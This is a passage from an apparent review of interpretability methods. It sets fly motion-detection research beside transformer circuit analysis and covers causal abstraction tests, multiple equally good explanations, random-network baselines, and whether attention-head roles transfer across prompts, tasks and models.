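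If the left point gets brighter (+1) and then the right point gets darker (−1), multiplication makes R −1, which is the signal for leftward motion, even though the changes went from left to right. As this predicts, the beetles turned against the direction of the sequence when they saw such changes.

Another algorithm can also detect direction. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed, from recordings in the rabbit's retina, that a delayed signal from one point blocks the response to the other:

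R(t) = max(0, A(t) − B(t − τ))

If the spot moves from left to right, A excites the cell before the inhibition from B arrives, so R is 1. If it moves from right to left, the delayed inhibition arrives just as the spot reaches A, so R is 0.

Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by comparing a cell's response to motion with the sum of its responses to each point alone. Multiplication makes the response to motion in the preferred direction larger than the sum, while blocking makes the response to motion in the opposite direction smaller.

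Researchers took more than fifty years to find cells that carry out the algorithm's steps. Most of the work used fruit flies, because experimenters can record from and silence single cell types in them.

| Step | Cells | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate brightening from darkening | L1 and L2 | Blocking L1 impairs responses to moving bright edges, and blocking L2 impairs responses to dark ones (Joesch and colleagues, 2010) |
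| Compare neighbouring points | T4 for bright edges, T5 for dark ones | Each has four subtypes, tuned to four different directions (Maisak and colleagues, 2013) |
| Subtract the opposite direction | LPi cells | Blocking them removes the inhibition that motion in the opposite direction normally causes in later cells (Mauss and colleagues, 2015) |

Silencing T4 and T5 together stopped flies from turning with a moving pattern. The flies could still turn towards a dark bar, so the loss was specific to motion.

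The delay and the multiplication were harder to find. In 2013 Shin-ya Takemura and colleagues mapped the connections to T4 with an electron microscope. Most of the inputs they identified came from two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, which seemed to cover slightly different points in the visual field and so looked like the algorithm's two inputs. Recordings the next year supported this by showing that Mi1 responded slightly later than Tm3.

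But in 2015, Georg Ammer and colleagues silenced the cells and found that flies needed Mi1 to detect moving bright edges at any speed, but needed Tm3 only for fast ones. If T4 multiplied the signals from Mi1 and Tm3, losing either should have abolished its response to motion at every speed.

In 2017, Takemura's team published a larger wiring map showing that T4 has more kinds of input, arranged in order along its dendrite. Motion in the preferred direction first reaches the points covered by Mi9 cells, then those covered by Mi1 and Tm3, then those covered by Mi4 and two other types. With three groups of inputs, a cell could strengthen its response to motion in one direction and block its response to motion in the opposite direction. Jürgen Haag and colleagues had already measured both effects in T4 in 2016 by stimulating neighbouring points separately and in sequence.

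Eyal Gruntman and colleagues disagreed in 2018 after recording T4's voltage directly. They found that fast excitation and delayed inhibition could explain the cell's preference for one direction of motion without any multiplication.

In 2022 Lukas Groschner and colleagues found a way for T4 to multiply after all. Mi9 inhibits T4 in the dark and stops when a bright edge arrives, just before Mi1 and Tm3 excite T4. As a simplified model, suppose the voltage rises by

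e / (e + i + 1)

where e is excitation and i is inhibition. Without excitation, the result is 0 whatever the inhibition. With e = 1 and i = 2 it is 0.25, and lifting the inhibition raises it to 0.5. A strong response therefore requires both excitation and release from inhibition, much as a product is large only if both factors are. When the team reduced the receptor that T4 uses to detect Mi9's signal, T4 became less selective for direction and the flies' turning changed too.

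So the fly seems to combine both algorithms. T4 cells approximately multiply their inputs, as Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed, and also receive delayed inhibition, as in Barlow and Levick's model. Behavioural experiments had supported the general idea of correlating inputs with a delay, but they couldn't show how many inputs were involved or that inhibition played a large part.

### Starting from the algorithm or from the parts

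Researchers can work top-down, starting from an algorithm and looking for its parts, or bottom-up, starting from parts and trying to infer what they do. Research on the fly shows the value of starting from an algorithm. Later researchers knew from Hassenstein and Reichardt's equation to look for two inputs from neighbouring points, a difference in timing between them, and a nonlinear step that combines them. Without the equation, the wiring map would have been a long list of inputs to T4 with no obvious purpose. Vilas and colleagues make the same point about speech, where researchers understood the brain areas better once they had proposed the steps involved.

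A top-down search can miss anything its algorithm leaves out. If Wang's team had looked only for heads that perform the three steps, they might have missed the negative and backup heads. The algorithm may also be wrong altogether. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. People would probably do this by ordinary addition, but the network represented the numbers as waves of several frequencies and combined those, so someone looking for the part that carries digits would not have found one.

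Bottom-up work can uncover such surprises, but it tends not to reveal what the parts are for, as with the worm's wiring map. Vilas and colleagues think this is partly because a brain circuit seldom corresponds to exactly one step of an algorithm.

Bottom-up researchers also make assumptions, often unstated, when they choose units, prompts and a way to measure the output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that circuits made of learned features may partly reflect the features researchers chose. The capitals study found similar groups using neurons, which is reassuring, though less so because the researchers already knew what to look for.

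Most circuit research starts with a task that people have defined, so it is less bottom-up than it appears. Researchers tend to pick tasks with a simple, known solution, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. Wang's team chose their task partly because it has an understandable algorithm, so their success is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a task chosen at random.

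Some newer work on the fly uses both approaches. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the measured connections between 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect motion in videos, letting the training set the cells' unknown properties. Although they gave it no recordings of real cells, its T4 and T5 cells came to respond most strongly to motion in particular directions, as they do in the fly, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

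## Testing whether a match is right, and whether it is the only one

If a part holds the result of one step of an algorithm, changing that part should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. A map, also called an alignment, assigns a part of the network to each of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm matches the network under this map if swapping a variable's value and swapping the matched part's activity always give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this framework to describe many of the field's methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

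### Swapping values in (a + b) + c

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes P = a + b and then P + c. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and its output is their sum. Someone who can't see these formulas might match P to either unit.

To test a match, a researcher performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance. The network runs on a base input, but one of its activations is replaced with the value it takes on a source input. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the source value of P is 9, so the algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

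| Part matched to P | Units after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (correct) | (9, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| h₂ (wrong) | (3, 6) | 9 | 12 |

Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree:

interchange accuracy = pairs with the same output / all pairs tested

If a, b and c can each be 0 or 1, there are 8 inputs and 64 ordered pairs of base and source. Matching P to h₁ scores 64 out of 64. Matching it to h₂ scores 20 out of 64, or 31%, because the outputs happen to agree whenever a + b − c is the same for both inputs. A wrong match can therefore score well above zero, and its score depends on which pairs the researcher tests.

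A network can also give the right answer for every input and still fail some interchange tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that was correct on all four of its possible inputs. It failed six of 32 tests, which covered two variables with 16 ordered pairs of inputs each, so its interchange accuracy was 81.25%. Further training raised this to 100% without changing the network's behaviour.

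Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Suppose the two units hold u = 0.6P + 0.8c and v = 0.8P − 0.6c, and the output is 1.4u + 0.2v, which still equals P + c. In the example above, swapping u alone gives 14.4 and swapping v alone gives 6.6, instead of the predicted 12. Swapping the combination 0.6u + 0.8v, which equals P, does give 12. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The rotation is trained to make the outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions.

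Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers was the most accurate of the three possible partial sums, probably because the model has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

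The total passed the test perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, before the model had done any adding. Anything that carries all the information about the answer will pass, so we learn almost nothing from this result about how the model adds. A high score is more impressive when the proposed algorithm specifies the intermediate steps in detail.

### Testing each step

Interchange accuracy usually compares only final outputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposed four axioms that also test the intermediate steps. The tests require translating activations into the algorithm's values, much as a probe does, and translating those values back into activations.

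| Where the algorithm takes over | Compare the value after the step | Compare the network's final output |
|---|---|---|
| From the input up to and including this step | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| For this step only, starting from the network's own values | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

An explanation has accuracy ε if each comparison agrees on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Testing the steps one at a time isn't enough, because their errors can add up. If an algorithm has ten steps and each disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the whole sequence could disagree on as many as 10%.

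Palumbo's team applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that predicts whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model is right 99.76% of the time. In the team's explanation, the first layer identifies what each clause contains and the second tests different combinations of true and false values for the variables. The team estimated each error rate with a confidence interval. If a test fails on none of 1,000 inputs, for example, the 95% interval still runs from 0 to about 0.4%.

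By these standards, a well-known earlier analysis of how a small transformer adds numbers on a circle was incomplete. Palumbo and colleagues point out that its evidence covers single steps but not sequences of them. They consider their own axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The choice of test also matters. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) found that each of the three methods accepts some explanations that another rejects.

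### How many explanations pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. The team tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave all the right answers without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

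A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways because its activity can take more than two values. If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. Counting both 1 and 2 as "on" makes it an OR gate, while counting only 2 as "on" makes it an AND gate. Each choice then allows different interpretations of the neurons in the next layer.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

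As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers of readings and matches, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

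The explanations differ less than these figures suggest. A circuit with a few unnecessary connections counts separately from the same circuit without them, so many of the 85 are probably variations on a few. But unnecessary connections can't explain why two different algorithms both matched perfectly. The networks were tiny, and nobody can run such a search on a language model. The team did find 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so using a larger network may not remove the problem.

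Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. But a claim such as "this head does the copying" is in doubt if an equally good explanation assigns the copying to another head. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little, since several can be equally simple.

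### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotations are a restricted kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, researchers could match any network to any algorithm for the task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Every input produces different activity in every layer.
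- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole input from a layer's activity and then calculate whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The third assumption ensures that, after the swap, some pattern of activity will produce the output the algorithm predicts, and the map can translate the result into that pattern. The match is perfect because the map itself performs the algorithm's calculations.

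Sutter's team showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. They used Pythia language models and a task in which the model completes a sentence about two people by supplying the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

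These maps had low interchange accuracy on test sentences with names that were absent from their training data. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on unseen sentences would not have revealed this problem.

### Which maps should count?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made similar arguments about physical objects. If any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, even a wall could count as running a word processor. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw this comparison in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, in their reply to Sutter's result. They accept that even a contrived map shows a minimal kind of implementation, because it gives control over the network's output. But they argue that it makes a poor explanation, since we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs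 or after more training.

One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If the child really uses a general procedure for comparing pairs, the procedure should also work when arrows replace the faces. A map fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect the procedure to work with arrows.

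This argument partly supports linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use a linear pattern. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model found to store such a variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do store some information that way. They therefore think the right restriction may differ between kinds of system and task. Sutter's team also advises choosing case by case, but says it has no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The argument that good maps should predict new behaviour seems stronger than any general case for linearity, because researchers can test it.

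Linear maps can mislead as well. Suppose a model's activity includes a number g for the subject's gender, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a number n that is negative for singular and positive for plural. Only n affects the verb. The base sentence is about a man, with activity (−3, −1), and the source sentence is about a woman, with activity (3, −1). Replacing the base's g + n with the source's, while keeping the base's g − n, changes the base activity to (0, 2). Because n is now positive, the model writes "are" instead of "is". This makes the subject's gender seem to control the verb's number, although the model never uses it for that.

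Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this a parasite feature in *Parasite Features*. It resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov's team described, but here both numbers can have real uses elsewhere in the model. Sutter and Yao's team produced the gender example in a Pythia model, then found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, where the proposed variable was the carry in two-digit addition. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value for 27 + 64 (carry) with its value for 18 + 11 (no carry) should change the answer from 91 to 81.

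A rotation couldn't match this variable reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map matched it with high accuracy. When the team removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% (±0.13 points). So the model hardly needs this subspace, though the drop is slightly larger than for random ones and other parts may have compensated.

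The geometry is stronger evidence. One direction in the subspace separated problems with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In a separate experiment, the team linked the same carry information to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry step should not allow.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with a standard method. Some points in its brain seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so noise alone made some of them look active.

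*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though such networks contain no learned mechanism to explain.

The position paper distinguishes four sources of error. The result may depend on chance, such as which inputs the researcher sampled. Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. The measurement may also not be relevant to the claim, as when someone reports a probe's success as evidence that a network computes a property. A larger sample reduces only the first problem.

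The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Interchange accuracy, for instance, estimates how often a match would hold over all pairs of inputs, but researchers calculate it from a sample of pairs, often using a search with a random starting point. They should therefore report its uncertainty. If several explanations pass, they should report all of them instead of picking one.

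An experiment with BERT shows how much it matters to compare a trained model with models that have random weights. The experiment used probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, based on activity from each layer of the trained model or of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

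A random network can do this well because different words still produce different activity, which a probe can learn from. The other layers may therefore contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but a probe's accuracy there is only weak evidence that training put the information in that form. Random weights are not the right comparison for every claim. For example, to find out whether a mechanism appeared together with an ability, it is more useful to compare the finished model with an earlier stage of its training.

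### Four checks

To compare a match with random networks, a researcher repeats the entire analysis on each of them, including any training of the map. The p-value is

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

Suppose a match has an interchange accuracy of 92%. If none of 20 random networks reaches that accuracy, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. When analysing random networks would take too much compute, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests substitutes that take less, such as randomising a single block or shuffling the labels.

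The natural comparison for a circuit is with random circuits of the same size. For Wang's 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, a researcher could draw many random sets of 26 heads, preferably with the same number from each layer as the circuit has, and calculate their faithfulness in the same way. This test is easy to pass, because a random set will usually miss the few heads that matter most. Replacing only a few of the circuit's heads with random ones is a harder test of whether each head belongs in the circuit.

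Researchers should also hold back some inputs until the map or circuit is final. Sutter's experiment with names shows that the held-back inputs should differ in kind from the ones used in the search.

The last check is to resample the data and run the search again. An interchange accuracy of 90% on 200 independent pairs has a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Pairs that share an input aren't independent, so resampling the inputs and forming new pairs from them is safer. The interval covers only the score, so the researcher also needs to check whether each search finds the same parts. A head that appears in 95 of 100 repeated searches is much more likely to belong to the circuit than one that appears in 40. None of these checks can show that an explanation is the only one, since two incompatible explanations could pass them all.

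### When a match fails

Low interchange accuracy shows that the algorithm, the chosen parts and the map don't all fit together on the inputs tested, but not which of them is wrong. The network may use a different algorithm, or the variable may be in another layer. The map may be too simple, or its training may have stopped at a poor solution. Running the same search on a network where the answer is known can show whether the method could have found the variable.

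The carry in Llama-3.1-8B is an example of this uncertainty. Plain rotations failed, which could have meant that the model doesn't add by carrying, or that it stores the carry in a more complicated form. A more flexible map seemed to support the second explanation, but the later tests suggested that the match was spurious. The model could still have a carry step in another form or another place.

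Failing to beat a random network removes a reason to believe an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is false. A failure on one of Palumbo's component axioms is more informative, because it shows the step where the algorithm and the network differ, if the translation between activations and values is right.

An algorithm can also be right for only some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues suspected this in the middle layers of GPT-2, where no partial sum matched perfectly. They combined several algorithms and chose among them based on the input. For some inputs, they used a trivial explanation that makes no claim about intermediate steps. When they required higher interchange accuracy, the more detailed algorithms could explain fewer inputs.

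## Checking that a role holds in other prompts, tasks and models

Most claims about a component's role are based on one kind of prompt, one task and one trained model, but the wording rarely makes this clear. Someone who reads that a head "performs addition" will assume that it does so whenever the model adds, and perhaps that other models have a similar head. Researchers have recently begun to test how well such claims hold for other prompts, tasks and models.

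### Four kinds of evidence

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence about an attention head. Ablating the head may impair the model's performance on a task. A probe may be able to read information about the task from the head's activity. Restoring the head's own activity in the same prompt after an ablation may repair the damage. Copying that activity into a different prompt may make the model perform the first prompt's computation. Researchers often combine the first three kinds of evidence to argue that a head holds an instruction such as "add", but according to Quirke, only the fourth tests whether the instruction still works in a new prompt.

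Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of 25 questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and family, Quirke set attention heads to zero and picked the five whose removal harmed that family most selectively. Adding a sixth family of factual questions for comparison made 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, the five heads clearly mattered more for the intended family than for any other. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations without the factual questions, but these included all three models and all five of these families.

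Transfer means copying a head's activity from one prompt, the source, into another, the target. Suppose the source asks what time it is 3 hours after 4:00, and the target asks what time it is 3 hours before 4:00. If the head holds the instruction to add, the copy should make the model favour 7:00 over 1:00 on the target. But the copied activity may also contain the answer or other details of the source prompt. As controls, Quirke therefore copied activity between prompts that asked for the same computation, and between prompts that had the same answer but asked for different computations. Quirke also tried random changes of matching size, and copied a prompt's activity back into itself, which should have no effect. A head passed only if copying its activity had a larger effect than the controls and changed which answer the model ranked first.

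Qwen's results on clock-time questions show that the first three kinds of evidence can support a head's role even when the fourth does not. The first two rows of the table cover all five heads, and the other rows cover the leading one, head 0 in the first layer.

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Set the heads to zero | The right answer's log-probability falls by 1.875 nats, against 0.486 at most for other families |
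| Readability | Train a probe on the heads' activity | The probe identifies a question's family with 77–91% accuracy, depending on the family |
| Repair | Restore the head's activity over the prompt | 82% of the damage from removing it disappears |
| Transfer | Copy its activity from an addition question into a subtraction question | The source's answer gains 1.209 nats, against 1.338 when both questions ask for the same computation |

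A nat is a unit of log-probability, so a fall of 1.875 nats divides the probability by e^1.875, or about 6.5. The transfer made the source's answer about 3.4 times as likely (1.209 nats), but the effect was larger in the same-computation control, which had no new instruction to transfer. The patch also raised the scores of impossible answers. It evidently moved general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. This fits a head in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the tokens themselves.

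Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test over the prompt, but none transferred. Their effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction or no larger than in the controls.

Some of these failures are less surprising given that the probe accuracies are for identifying the family of a question, not the operation within it. For the leading Mistral head on comparisons, a probe identified the operation, such as "largest" or "closest", only 4% of the time, when guessing among five would give about 20%. For the leading Mistral head on dates, a probe was right 56% of the time, when guessing between two would give about 50%. Copying either head's activity was unlikely to transfer an instruction that a probe couldn't find there. The five Llama heads for digits are a better test, because a probe could identify the operation from one of them 92% of the time, but copying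 the activity of all five changed the model's answer on only about 1% of prompts.

Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable instruction at all. In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the head tests all used this harder kind of prompt. For a second check, Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract. Only one stored the operation in a compact form. In that copy, the intervention raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random change.

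Another experiment tested Qwen on problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A probe easily distinguished addition from subtraction in the parentheses, but shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

Quirke says explicitly that these results don't prove that the models lack a transferable instruction. MLP blocks, directions in the residual stream or larger groups of heads might hold one. No positive control matched the case of a head overriding an explicit instruction in a real model, and the original transfer results lack a complete set of confidence intervals. A head can also have a real role that doesn't transfer. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mostly send a position to ignore, which would be wrong if the names were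 in other places in the sentence.

### The same heads under different instructions

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt specified whether the links A → B, B → C and A → C were present. One question was whether the first two links were both present, forming a path, and the other was about the direct link from A to C.

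The study, from October 2026, used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers followed three heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. For all but the smallest model, they say they divided the layers into three ranges and found the heads in each whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. They then picked three heads, at least two of which contributed to the right answer, so they selected heads for helping with the answer rather than for changing with the question.

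To measure how much one head influences another, they pushed its output up and then down by two standard deviations, along the direction that distinguishes the two questions:

influence = (later response to the upward push − later response to the downward push) / 4

In the smallest Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct link, while its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These effects are small, since pushing H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by only 1–2% of a standard deviation. But the pattern of influence changed with the question in all five models.

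The researchers also compared changes in influence with changes in importance, which is the drop in the logit difference when a part is set to its average. In the four models, the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance, but the point in the residual stream accounted for nearly all of the importance pattern. When they included only the three heads, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The evidence that influence changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes more than importance.

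A second experiment had a much larger effect. The researchers asked Gemma and Qwen whether fact 1 was present. Without changing the written question, they added a vector to an early layer. This vector represented the difference between asking about fact 2 and asking about fact 1. In both models, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, while random edits of the same size switched none. The edit also made H2 and H3 respond mostly to fact 2 instead of fact 1. In Gemma, fact 2's share of H3's response rose by 97 percentage points.

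Whether the heads changed roles depends on how we describe the role. After the edit, H3 no longer responded to fact 1, but it still responded to whichever fact the model was looking up. Similarly, an induction head copies "Dursley" in one text and "Potter" in another without changing its role. Neither H2 nor H3 alone controls which fact the model looks up, since restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

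Knowing the current task also helped predict how a change would spread. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how H3 responds to H2 with and without the edit, then predicted H3's response to a different change at H2. Using the estimate for the matching condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The estimates and predictions used the same prompts, so this doesn't show that the estimates would work on new prompts.

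### Parts that several tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that roles carry over to other tasks. It compares the task with Mary and John to one about coloured objects, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and then ask for the pencil's colour. Of the 32 heads in GPT-2 Medium that belonged to either circuit, 25 (78%) belonged to both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to guide the heads that copy the answer, steering them away from "John" in the first task and towards the pencil's colour in the second.

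GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the wrong name in the other task, were active but spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and one negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads affect the copying heads in the same way in both tasks, even though they don't normally help with the colour task. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

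The overlap alone would have been much weaker evidence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, logic and school science questions. For each example they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of its examples. They then calculated a specificity gap:

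gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

| Parts in the circuit | Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Two tasks may share such parts without sharing any step of an algorithm.

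The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to another. Learned features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. The results also depended on how the researchers ranked the parts. With heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that two ranking methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on the Jaccard index) than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56).

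It therefore helps to compare what shared heads do, as Merullo's team did, as well as count them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, on average, 73% of the heads it linked to a task were the same in two styles of prompt, and that these shared heads produced the same outputs in both. But it also reports that a head used by different tasks often produces a different output for each.

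Different lists of heads can also share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different relations returned different heads, but the results repeatedly included a common component that worked across relations. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads chosen on symbolic prompts kept some of their effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may help weigh evidence or only help produce the answer.

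### Retraining the model

A role might hold for every prompt and still belong to only one trained model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same text. Each neuron's score was

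excess correlation = average best match among neurons in the other models − average best match among randomly rotated directions

If a neuron's best matches in the other four models have an average correlation of 0.85, and the best rotated directions average 0.25, its score is the difference, 0.60. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, scored above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

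Most of these "universal" neurons had clear meanings. For example, one was active in medical text, and another lowered the scores of numbers that could be recent years. Gurnee and colleagues say that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. The other neurons don't necessarily have functions unique to one model, because a second model might split the same function between two neurons, neither of which would closely match the original.

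Attention heads recur more often, at least when compared by their attention maps. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 50 copies each of small models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and five copies of a 12-layer version of GPT-2 small. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention map in the same layer of another copy. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts made the matches worse. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed prediction error.

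These similarities may overstate how much the heads have in common. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will have similar attention maps even if they move different information. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more alike across copies than the heads were, so the copies may use different heads to arrive at similar information.

The parts that perform a role can even change during a single training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training and found them least persistent in the middle layers. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that over 80% of those neurons stayed universal between steps 100,000 and 300,000. It also describes other work that found much less stability in OLMo-7B, where the 1% of neurons most responsible for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between copies of the model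 saved tens of thousands of steps apart.

A type of head can also have a different effect in a larger model. Merullo's team found that GPT-2 Medium has every class of head in Wang's GPT-2 small circuit. But the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, whereas the one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its score.

### One rhythm from many circuits

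Neuroscientists had already found both problems in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker and two other cell types, LP and PY, fire in turn.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, which made 20,250,000 circuits. Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) fired in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the ranges recorded from 99 lobsters. The 452,516 circuits (2.2%) that passed included all 150 combinations of cell versions.

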